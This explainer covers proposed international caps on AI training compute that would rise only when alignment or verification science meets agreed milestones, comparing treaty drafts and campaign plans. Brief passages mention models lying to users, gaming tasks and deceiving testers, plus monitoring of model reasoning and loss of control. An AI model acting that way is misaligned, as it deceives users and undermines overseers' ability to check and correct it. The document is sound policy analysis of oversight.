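# Limiting AI training compute until alignment science reaches agreed milestones

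## The proposal: one limit for every developer until the science improves

A compute limit with safety milestones is a proposed cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a single artificial intelligence (AI) model. Governments would raise the cap only once researchers could show defined progress in making AI systems safe or in checking that they are safe. The same cap would apply to every developer, whatever its safety record.

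The idea appears most fully in treaty drafts. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, before people know how to do it safely. They admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, proposed a related but voluntary measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would promise not to cross "common limits" until there is a concrete advance in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

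### Training compute

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, its weights, and there may be hundreds of billions of them or more. Training is the process that sets them. A computer runs data through the model, measures how far the output is from what it should have been, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the whole process, and the unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: roughly, one addition or multiplication. More weights, more data and more passes over the same data all push the total up. (FLOP counts work done. The speed of a chip is a different quantity, FLOP per second.)

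These numbers are easier to grasp in terms of hardware. Nvidia's H100, the data-centre chip that the MIRI draft uses as its reference, performs up to 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would perform 10^22 FLOP (a 1 followed by 22 zeros) in about a week and 10^24 FLOP in two years. In practice, training runs well below the rated speed, so the true times are longer.

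Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, anyone could train freely below 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need approval and would work under inspection. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. That limit is low enough to have forbidden DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP and which Scher and colleagues describe as near the frontier in 2025.

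Frontier training now goes well beyond that. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The sixteen chips would need two centuries to perform 10^26 FLOP. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum discussion of the figure, pointed out that "most" allows for exceptions. The largest models are probably among them. An outside estimate in *my picture of the present in ai* puts Anthropic's Mythos at about 10^27 FLOP. It assumes 300 megawatts of power, enough to run about 200,000 H100s. Running for three months at 40% of their rated speed, and at 8-bit precision, which roughly doubles that speed, those chips would perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

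### Why plans cap compute

People worry about what a model can do, and Scher and colleagues say outright that they would rather limit capability than compute. But no one can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, and by the time anyone has tested it, any dangerous model already exists. Compute can be estimated in advance, because a developer planning a run has to decide how many chips to use and for how long, and can multiply to get the total. The draft would have developers report that estimate before they start.

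Compute also tracks capability reasonably well, since the general performance of AI models improves fairly predictably as developers use more of it, and it leaves physical traces. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) has become the standard account of these properties. The technical inputs to AI development are data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are very hard to control because anyone can copy them easily. Compute requires chips, and frontier training takes thousands of specialised ones, usually in large data centres that draw a great deal of electricity. A small number of companies dominate the key steps in making these chips. So a government can find the chips, count them and keep them from people who shouldn't have them. Outside researchers already do some of this counting. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026)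 report in *The Epoch Brief* that, according to the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

To help enforce the limit, the MIRI draft would ban clusters of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. A developer who tried to cheat with a cluster within that size would need the two years calculated above just to reach the legal maximum for training compute.

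Pachocki's limits would rest mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Perplexity tracks capability more closely than compute does, but it has two problems. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's models split words into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece and would make them look closer to any fixed limit than they are. A count of operations avoids both problems because it can include every stage of training and does not depend on how a model splits words.

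Training compute is still a proxy for how dangerous a model is. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year (algorithmic progress), so a fixed limit would allow increasingly capable models. Some specialised models could also be dangerous at a small scale, and a limit on large training runs would not cover them.

### Alignment, and two things called verification

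Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and overseers intend, including when nobody is watching. It is a hard research problem because a model's behaviour emerges from training instead of being written line by line by engineers. Nobody can write a goal directly into the weights, or tell with any certainty why the model made a particular choice or what it would do in a situation unlike its training. In 2025 Scher and colleagues pointed to much easier problems that developers had failed to solve: users could still talk models into forbidden outputs, and models sometimes lied to users or gamed their tasks despite efforts to stop them. Kaplan, whose company sells such models, was still writing of "our uncertainties about alignment" in December 2026.

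Plans of this kind also talk a lot about verification, and the word covers two quite separate activities.

Verification can mean checking what an AI system will do or checking that states are keeping an agreement. For the first, researchers test the model, try to interpret its internal workings, or monitor its written reasoning as it works. Pachocki's example of a milestone, a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning, belongs here. For the second, inspectors locate chips, visit data centres, and try to tell whether a machine is training a new model or running an old one.

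Checking that developers obey the limit and judging when to relax it take different skills. An inspector could prove that a data centre never exceeded 10^24 FLOP without learning whether the model trained there is honest, and even a perfect understanding of that model would not reveal a hidden second data centre. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) says that the mechanisms for checking the restrictions and for checking whether the time has come to relax them "might not overlap much."

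A plan may loosen its rules only when there is progress in checking models or in checking whether states comply. Progress in checking models is an obvious condition. Progress in checking states matters too, because a higher limit brings legal models closer to dangerous ones and leaves less warning if somebody cheats. Governments might therefore accept a higher limit only once inspectors had better tools. Scher and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for chips, in which built-in tamper-resistant devices would allow more use with fewer inspections. But better inspection alone would be a poor reason to raise a limit that exists because of misaligned AI, since it makes the agreement easier to enforce without making any model safer.

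The two activities overlap in one case, when several countries want to judge together whether a new model is safe. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, doubts that they could easily do so without sharing the algorithms behind the model. Rival countries want to keep those algorithms secret.

### One condition for the field, or a review for each applicant

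Under a field-wide condition, somebody judges once, for all developers, whether the science has advanced far enough, and no developer applies for individual permission. Licensing is the more familiar way to regulate a dangerous technology. Each developer applies and submits a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular use), and a regulator approves or rejects the application.

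Suppose two laboratories have both reached the limit. One has never had a serious incident, publishes its test results, lets outsiders probe its models and delays releases when something looks wrong. The other does the minimum. Under licensing, the careful laboratory could submit its evidence and train something larger if the regulator found it persuasive. Under a field-wide condition, it would be held to the same number of FLOP as its careless rival.

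The limit would apply even to a laboratory with a good safety record. Such a record is evidence that the staff are competent and that models up to the present size have not done anything terrible in their hands. But the decision concerns a model more capable than any they have built, and the laboratory would have to show that this model will pursue the intended aims in unfamiliar situations and when unobserved. If nobody has a method for showing that, the laboratory can't show it and the regulator can't assess its application. Scher and colleagues write, "Nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values," and they include regulators and international standards bodies in that. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, an earlier MIRI paper by Barnett and Scher (2025), accordingly puts the burden on the whole discipline, calling for a halt "until the field achieves justified confidence" that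 work can resume without catastrophic risk.

The case for a single limit depends almost entirely on the premise that no developer can yet produce adequate evidence of safety. Someone who thinks the best laboratories can already do so, at least for the next modest increase in capability, should prefer licensing. The premise is much more plausible for a large jump in capability than for a small one, where the behaviour of existing models is a better guide.

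There are two further arguments for judging the field as a whole. The first is that safety methods are easy to share. A technique for detecting whether a model is deceiving its testers should, with some adaptation, work on other developers' models, so a real advance helps all of them at once. The second is that a single limit gives companies less reason to race. Finke describes a race among companies that want, or say they want, to go slower and spend more on safety, but fear that the others would overtake them. Licensing keeps that race going, since whoever gets approval first pulls ahead. Under a single limit, no laboratory gains a lead by filing early or overstating its evidence. The same reasoning applies to countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in just six months.

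A shared limit doesn't improve every incentive. If every developer benefits equally from a breakthrough in alignment, each has some reason to let the others pay for it. The judges also still face pressure to decide that the milestones have been met, now from the whole industry. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard at satisfying the condition, whatever its intent.

A single limit would also hold back careful developers along with careless ones, and deprive people of the benefits of what they would have built. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up beneficial uses of AI and the American lead in it, and would hurt industry and financial markets. Carlsmith, who thinks the case for restraint is strong in principle, worries more that international versions would concentrate power or unwisely give up ground to authoritarian regimes.

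A less obvious drawback is that when the limit rises, it rises for careless developers too. Even if the field knows how to make a larger model safe, some developers may not take the necessary steps. This is a good reason to combine a limit based on the field's progress with individual review, which can control who may train models just below that limit. The MIRI draft does this in part. Inspectors would have to approve each training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the draft allows supervised exceptions above the limit for purposes such as medical technology and safety testing.

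### The four working parts

Finke summarizes the mechanism in one sentence: "Once a certain condition is met, the limit is increased." This mechanism has four parts, and a plan can fail at any of them.

The limit is a number of FLOP, together with rules about what counts towards it. The condition is whatever has to be true before the number goes up. Finke calls this a *relaxation condition*, and it can be as simple as five years passing. A milestone is a relaxation condition that requires a defined advance in alignment or verification science. The certifier is the body that declares the milestone met. It might be a panel of scientists, a new international organisation or the governments themselves. Even a demanding condition does little if the certifier can declare it met without checking properly. The rule for raising the limit sets how far it goes up each time. Finke envisages gradual increases,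 each ending one phase of the agreement and starting another. A large enough increase would amount to ending the agreement.

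## What the limit restricts and why it must be adjusted

MIRI's draft treaty (Scher et al.) sets three thresholds. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for those from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, and cap post-training at 10^23 FLOP per run. Post-training is the further work that developers do on a model after the long first stage, in which it learns general patterns from a huge dataset.

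The draft treaty caps post-training compute because of models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments cannot recall those copies or stop people from running them, but they can forbid large modifications. The draft therefore counts any training of a pre-treaty model as post-training. Since the definitions set the cap per run, a final text would also need a rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, so that developers could not evade the cap by splitting training into smaller runs.

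The limit covers other loopholes better. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches over training settings all count as training. Operations count either in full or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so nobody can lower the total by changing the number format.

Scher and colleagues chose the upper threshold of 10^24 because they expect models below that scale, trained with 2025 methods, not to be dangerous, and because they wanted to leave some room for better methods. They chose the lower threshold of 10^22 because models trained at that scale had so far seemed innocuous, and because a run of that size takes 16 H100s about a week, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed it by accident. Scher and colleagues admit that both thresholds are guesses, because nobody knows at what scale dangerous capabilities appear.

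For a training run between the two thresholds, a developer would give its code, and supervised access to its data, to the treaty's technical body. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model and order a pause if something looked worrying. It would also learn how capable a model people can get from a medium-sized run, which it needs to know to adjust the thresholds.

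### How far below the frontier the limit lies

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the limit. GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP, close to a thousand times the limit, according to New York Times figures cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, projects 2 × 10^28 FLOP for a model in 2028.

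A treaty with these numbers would limit new models to about a thousandth of the training compute used for the largest existing ones, which could stay in use. How long this gap serves as a buffer depends on how quickly developers learn to build more capable models with less compute.

AI developers have been finding ways to do more with less training compute all along. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* describes one case. Grok 4, despite its large training compute, did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some people attribute this to weaker algorithms.

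### Why a fixed limit does not freeze capability

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a run of 10^24 FLOP will achieve what would take *r*^*t* × 10^24 FLOP today. Scher and colleagues use *r* = 3, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues on models trained between 2012 and 2023. Since 3^5 = 243, after five years a legal run would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP now, even if nobody had broken the limit or voted to raise it. That is about half the compute used to train Grok 4.

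To hold capability constant, the limit would have to fall by the same factor. It would be 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10^23 after two and about 4 × 10^21 after five. It would reach the monitoring line after about 4.2 years, when 3^*t* = 100. From then on, every legal run would be too small to need approval, so there would be no monitored band. If the monitoring line fell at the same rate, it would be about 4 × 10^19 FLOP after five years, which a single H100 at full speed can perform in half a day.

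The rule about hardware has the same problem. Scher and colleagues note that the largest cluster allowed outside monitored sites, 16 H100s, must also shrink threefold a year to give inspectors the same assurance. At that rate, the limit would fall to one chip after two and a half years. They think inspectors could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips but might struggle to find clusters of fewer than 100. Eventually, ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

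### Newer estimates of the rate

The threefold figure is now at the low end of the range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a two- to sixfold improvement a year, citing a 2024 study. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about a threefold improvement, but bases this on the falling price of running models rather than the compute needed to train them.

Most of the higher estimates come from choosing a level of capability, finding the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and measuring how quickly the compute required falls. Scher did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The median across capability levels was a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. Scher's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2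 to 200. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method and found falls from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10, but it had few models to fit trends to and describes the method as quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

The rate matters a great deal for the treaty:

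| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Limit must reach 10^22 after | A 10^24 run matches a 10^27 run of today after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | low end of the range from Epoch AI | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | best guess from Epoch AI | 2 years | 3 years |
| 20-fold | forecast from MIRI | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 60-fold | weighted average from MIRI | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

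These times assume that progress under a limit would continue at its past rate, and it might not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. In the paper's experiments, the transformer's advantage over the older design grew from 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If past progress worked like this, much of it came from developers using more compute every year, which a limit would prevent.

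A cautious negotiator might find the argument plausible but decline to base a treaty on it, and the evidence supports that caution.

The researchers' largest experiments used 10^18 FLOP, and they extrapolated the results to 10^23. They also left out improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks account for a large part of recent progress. Developers can keep improving data at a fixed scale, for example through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. The MIRI draft would leave today's largest models running, so they could serve as teachers for years. Inspectors could refuse such methods in monitored runs, but nobody would check runs below 10^22 FLOP.

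Progress would probably slow under a limit, but negotiators who planned for exactly threefold would still be taking a considerable risk.

### Lowering the limit

The direct remedy is to lower the compute limit as training methods improve. This leaves scientists free to study and publish what they like, and inspectors can keep counting operations.

If the treaty fixes a schedule in advance, everyone knows what is coming and nobody has to negotiate each cut. But somebody has to choose how fast the limit falls. If the schedule assumes threefold progress a year and actual progress is tenfold, after three years legal training runs will have 37 times the effective compute the treaty intended. If the schedule assumes tenfold and actual progress is threefold, the limit will be 37 times stricter than it needs to be and will forbid a lot of harmless work. Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues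 estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

The alternative is to let experts adjust the threshold as evidence comes in. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as part of a "Compute Pause Button", which is meant to make training above a threshold physically difficult as well as illegal. Chips would have tamper-proof limits on the operations they perform, and large clusters could shut down automatically when they pass a threshold. Governments would keep a registry of chips, check who buys them, and control exports and production. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of the hardware is not ready.

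They expect better methods to make any fixed threshold outdated soon. They propose a panel that meets regularly and can act fast, much as the European Commission can update the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act without a full vote in Parliament. The panel would run a broad set of capability tests and lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than any earlier one. It could react only after somebody had trained the more efficient model, so the limit needs a safety margin. Developers would also have a reason to hide their best methods, since revealing them would lower the limit for everyone.

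In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Either country could therefore bring back the older, looser limit by withholding its consent. A schedule that tightened the limit unless both countries agreed to suspend it would be much harder to weaken.

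Governments can't keep lowering the limit forever, whatever method they use. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades. After twenty years of threefold annual algorithmic progress, the limit would have to be about 3 × 10^14 FLOP, which one H100 performs in a third of a second. The treaty would have to regulate home computers long before the limit fell that far.

Some improvements also avoid the compute limit altogether. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points to models that become more capable when they run for longer on each problem, which adds nothing to their training compute. Barnett also worries about methods for spreading one training run across many small clusters, each legal on its own. The limit restricts the size of each run but not the number of runs. The largest data centre that Epoch AI lists has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40% of their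 rated speed, those chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP every hour. A company with that much hardware could test a great many new methods without exceeding the limit.

### Restricting research

The other remedy is to slow the improvement itself. The MIRI draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on distributed training and better AI chips. Officials would classify each restricted topic as controlled, meaning researchers could continue under monitoring, or as prohibited, which would also rule out funding, teaching and publishing. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

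Scher and colleagues write that they "are not excited about the prospect of restricting research," which they say is normally a bad idea. They argue for it here because capability grows through both compute and algorithms, so limiting only one leaves the other free to grow. The arithmetic supports their case. If restricting research meant the limit had to fall only 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, it would take about 11 years to reach 10^22 instead of 4.2. At 1.2-fold a year, it would take 25.

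Barnett goes further and thinks governments would need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. That seems right if progress is anywhere near 60-fold a year. If progress is threefold a year, a limit set well below the frontier could work without them for a few years.

Enforcement would be the hard part. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier work. They suggest interviewing researchers, monitoring who employs them and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. These measures might well catch a large secret programme, but they are much less likely to catch a few people developing a new approach on common hardware, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and tens of millions of people may know the basics of AI. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries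 that refuse to cooperate, and that states may not let inspectors into classified programmes.

A ban on publishing training methods would also restrict freedom of inquiry. Since 1946, United States law has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. A ban on publishing training methods would affect a far larger and more open field. Officials would have to decide which ideas count as progress towards superintelligence, and some methods that make models safer may also make them more capable.

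AI systems that can do AI research would undermine this remedy almost completely, because restrictions on human researchers would not apply to them. Barnett says companies are racing to build such systems. If they succeed, governments would have to monitor how existing models are used, which is much harder than detecting large training runs.

The two remedies work best together. Research restrictions slow the progress that weakens the limit, and lowering the limit offsets the progress that continues anyway. Neither is reliable enough on its own for a halt lasting decades.

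### A maintenance rule alongside the milestones

The milestones determine only when the compute limit may rise. If the limit stayed fixed until then, models trained within it could grow more capable each year even if alignment researchers missed every milestone. A treaty therefore needs a separate rule for lowering the limit, which specifies who lowers it, on what evidence, and what happens if they cannot agree.

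The same rule determines how much a later increase allows developers to do. Suppose that training methods become three times as efficient each year, and that the limit rises tenfold when the field meets its first milestone after five years. If the limit has stayed at 10^24 FLOP, it rises to 10^25, and a legal run can then do what would take 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP today, more than twice the compute of GPT-6 Astra. If the limit has fallen on schedule to 4 × 10^21, it rises to 4 × 10^22, which allows only what 10^25 FLOP can do today.

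## How published plans word the condition for lifting the limit

A rule for lowering the limit keeps it effective while alignment research continues, but a plan also needs a condition for lifting the limit. Of the published treaties, only the one Andrea Miotti drafted in 2023 has a scientific condition in its articles. The paper accompanying MIRI's agreement lists possible conditions. The other plans are mostly statements or essays that nobody has turned into law.

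The best-known early call for a pause set its length in months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They were to use the time to agree on safety rules. No leading laboratory stopped. Even if they all had, the six months could have ended before anyone learned how to make the next model safe.

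Later plans mostly replaced the fixed period with a condition. The limit stays until somebody shows that raising it is safe, whereas developers could simply wait out a fixed pause.

### What the plans limit

Some plans cap training compute, some forbid superintelligence itself, and several do both. Where a plan does both, raising the compute limit would not make superintelligence legal.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that states prohibit AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", measured in FLOP. A separate paragraph would prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of compute. The clause on lifting covers only the threshold, so the second prohibition would remain after the threshold was lifted. Miotti presumably meant both to end together, but the articles don't provide for that.

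Scher and colleagues use the same structure in the MIRI agreement, which limits compute and also forbids superintelligence "by any means". *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The draft treaty shares most of its articles with the MIRI agreement but gives the decisions to a different council.

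FLI's October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and does not mention compute. The full wording is in FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) would cap both the total compute that goes into a model and the speed at which it runs, so that AI doesn't become too powerful or too fast for people to manage. Aguirre, FLI's executive director, wants to prevent both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the essay as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

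The campaign group ControlAI wants to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for at least 20 years. *A Narrow Path* sets out its plan for doing so. ControlAI now bases its lobbying of legislators on that plan, and describes the lobbying in *The Direct Institutional Plan*. Aguirre endorses *A Narrow Path* and calls it the more centralised of the two proposals, since a single international body would carry out all frontier development.

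PauseAI, another campaign group, wants a pause on training the most powerful general-purpose systems until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control.

The table compares the plans that have a treaty text or a developed proposal.

| Plan | What it limits | What has to come first | Who decides | If nobody shows anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 treaty | Training compute; separately, human-level AI and superintelligence | "Compelling evidence" of the ability to build and deploy them safely | A future international agency | The limit stays, and states review it every year |
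| FLI's 2025 statement, in Hardin | Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Nobody named | The prohibition stays |
| Barnett and Scher, May 2025 | Frontier AI development and deployment | "Justified confidence" that there will be no catastrophe | Nobody named | The halt continues, for centuries if necessary |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Training compute, some research, and superintelligence | Nothing in the articles; the paper suggests four conditions | The United States and China, by consensus | The agreement has no end date |
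| If Anyone Builds It, 2025 treaty | Training compute, some research, and superintelligence | Nothing | Fifteen states by majority vote for compute; every party for the ban on superintelligence | The treaty has no end date |
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence | Stable international institutions, then scientific foundations | An international oversight system | The measures should hold for at least 20 years |
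| Aguirre | Compute for training and running AI; AGI and superintelligence | Scientific understanding, the capacity to govern AI, and a global discussion | Governments for the caps; "humanity as a whole" for superintelligence | The caps stay, and may have to tighten |

Miotti, FLI, and Barnett and Scher all make lifting the limit depend on a scientific finding. Aguirre does the same for superintelligence but not for the compute caps. Scher and colleagues suggest scientific conditions without making them binding, and the book's treaty has no scientific conditions. A separate objection is that these conditions may be too vague to apply.

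### What the science would have to show

Miotti's treaty would commit states to negotiate the creation of an international agency to research how to control very powerful AI. The agency could lift the threshold once it had "compelling evidence that they are able to safely build and deploy" human-level AI and superintelligence. "They" seems to mean the agency's staff. If so, the condition is about the agency's own competence, which the agency itself would judge.

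Lifting the threshold would also free every other developer, including careless ones. A 2025 revision of the treaty did not change the clause.

The standard is extremely high, because it requires evidence about superintelligence itself. It doesn't specify how much evidence would justify a model slightly larger than today's limit allows. The agency could also "adjust" the threshold under a separate power, and the treaty sets no test for using it. In principle, the agency could raise the limit a little every year without ever finding compelling evidence. Miotti probably didn't intend this, since the treaty's summary mentions only lowering the thresholds as methods improve.

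Scher and colleagues give the most detailed list of conditions, though they say the details are open to debate. They write that the conditions "may include" four things, two of them scientific. One is a strong alignment research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems. The other is "an established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods" (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

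That consensus would have to form before a superintelligence existed, so nobody could test the methods on one. The track record is probably meant to help with this. If researchers' methods have worked on successive generations of models, people have some reason to trust them on a generation that nobody has built. That reason is not decisive, because Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in AI so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure.

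Requiring a years-long record also adds a waiting period to the scientific condition. Even if someone published a complete and correct solution to alignment next month, the field would still need years of success to meet the condition.

Barnett and Scher require "justified confidence" that AI will not lead to catastrophes such as misuse by terrorists, war between great powers, permanent authoritarian rule or loss of control over AI. A perfect alignment method would therefore not be enough, because an AI that does what its owner wants could still help an owner seize a country.

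They think the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for solving the known technical problems. Their research questions include whether, instead of making today's methods safe, people could improve human intelligence, emulate whole brains in software, or develop other kinds of AI with better safety properties. If one of those worked, governments might never have a reason to lift the restrictions on today's methods.

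However, their halt would loosen gradually. Some narrow uses, such as those in biology and medicine, would be legal from the start, and governments would permit more as people came to understand AI better. Miotti's clause has no intermediate stage.

FLI's condition is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The word "will" makes this more demanding than it may look, because scientists would have to agree both that a safe method of building superintelligence exists and that companies would use it.

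Signatories expect different things from the statement. Hardin quotes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who wants scientists to work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment or malicious use. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry thinks that, by definition, nobody could understand or control superintelligence. If Fry is right, scientists can never reach the consensus required to lift the prohibition, and it is permanent.

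Aguirre makes two separate decisions depend on science. The compute caps are "adjustable as appropriate", and governments could raise or lower them as people learn how capability grows with compute. If models near the cap turned out to be weaker than expected, governments could raise it without any progress in alignment. Creating superintelligence would be a later and much larger decision, which people should make only with "deep scientific understanding of AI in hand".

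Aguirre would license individual systems below the caps, and this part of the essay comes closest to a measurable standard. Before developing the most capable systems, developers would have to provide guarantees, each giving the probability of something happening and a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already calculate expected failure rates this way.

This standard applies to one developer's system at a time, so it is a licensing standard. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that also relies on case-by-case scrutiny, with audits and oversight above a compute threshold. Negotiators could still use Aguirre's definition for a field-wide condition by asking whether anyone has a method that produces such numbers for a whole class of models, and whether those numbers are credible.

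### Public consent and institutions

Most of the plans require more than science. FLI's statement requires both scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in", so neither alone would be enough to lift the prohibition. The prohibition is "not lifted before" both conditions hold, so meeting them would allow governments to lift it but not oblige them to.

FLI published a poll of Americans along with the statement. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development of AI, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Hardin presents this as evidence that public buy-in is missing. That is fair for the United States in 2025, but the 64% figure also suggests that the two conditions are connected. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and controllable, some of the opposition would presumably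 disappear, and the second condition, public buy-in, would be easier to meet than it looks from the poll.

Solving alignment might not end all the opposition, because it gives people who object to losing their jobs or their say in public life no reason to change their minds. FLI's condition lets them block the lifting of the limit, which a purely scientific milestone would not.

The other two conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest are institutional: strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. They add that world leaders may want progress on unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability before lifting the limit. No alignment result would settle these political problems.

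If the monitored project has to exist first, lifting the limit would most naturally mean letting that project exceed it while everyone else stays below. Six months earlier, Barnett and Scher had imagined a project of this kind running *during* the halt, as an exception to it. It would be an international scientific effort, something like the physics laboratory CERN, working slowly on advanced AI. A project that runs during the halt could help produce the evidence for ending it, but one that governments create only as they prepare to lift the restrictions would come too late to do much of that.

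Miotti's treaty has an institutional condition too, but only in the preamble, where the states declare that nobody should create human-level AI or superintelligence until the international community is confident it can control them and the "necessary national and international governance measures" exist. The clause that lets the agency lift the threshold includes only the scientific condition. A state that wanted to delay could cite the preamble, since it guides interpretation, but the agency could still find compelling evidence and lift the threshold before governments had put any of those measures in place.

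Aguirre wants the "governance capacity" to build superintelligence safely, and a "meaningful global inclusive discussion" beforehand. A discussion is easier to achieve than public buy-in, since people can take part and still object. But Aguirre also wants humanity as a whole to make the decision deliberately, which implies something more like consent. PauseAI's condition of democratic control concerns who would govern the systems once they existed, so a country could in theory satisfy it without asking its citizens whether they wanted the systems.

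ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* sets out a plan in three phases, with institutions built first. In the first phase, countries pass laws and create bodies that prevent uncontrolled AI. In the second, they build an international system that can survive geopolitical rivalry. Humanity concentrates on the scientific foundations for transformative AI under human control only in the third phase. These foundations include a way to measure intelligence and methods for engineering AI that is safe by design.

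This third phase is a research programme. It resembles the milestones that other plans lack, because researchers could develop a science of measuring intelligence and recognise when they had done so. But ControlAI presents this work as what humanity could do once it is secure, and *A Narrow Path* does not make a higher limit depend on any particular result.

### Who could raise the limit

A treaty's voting rules determine how easily governments could raise the limit without meeting its conditions, and the two MIRI-style treaties have sharply different rules.

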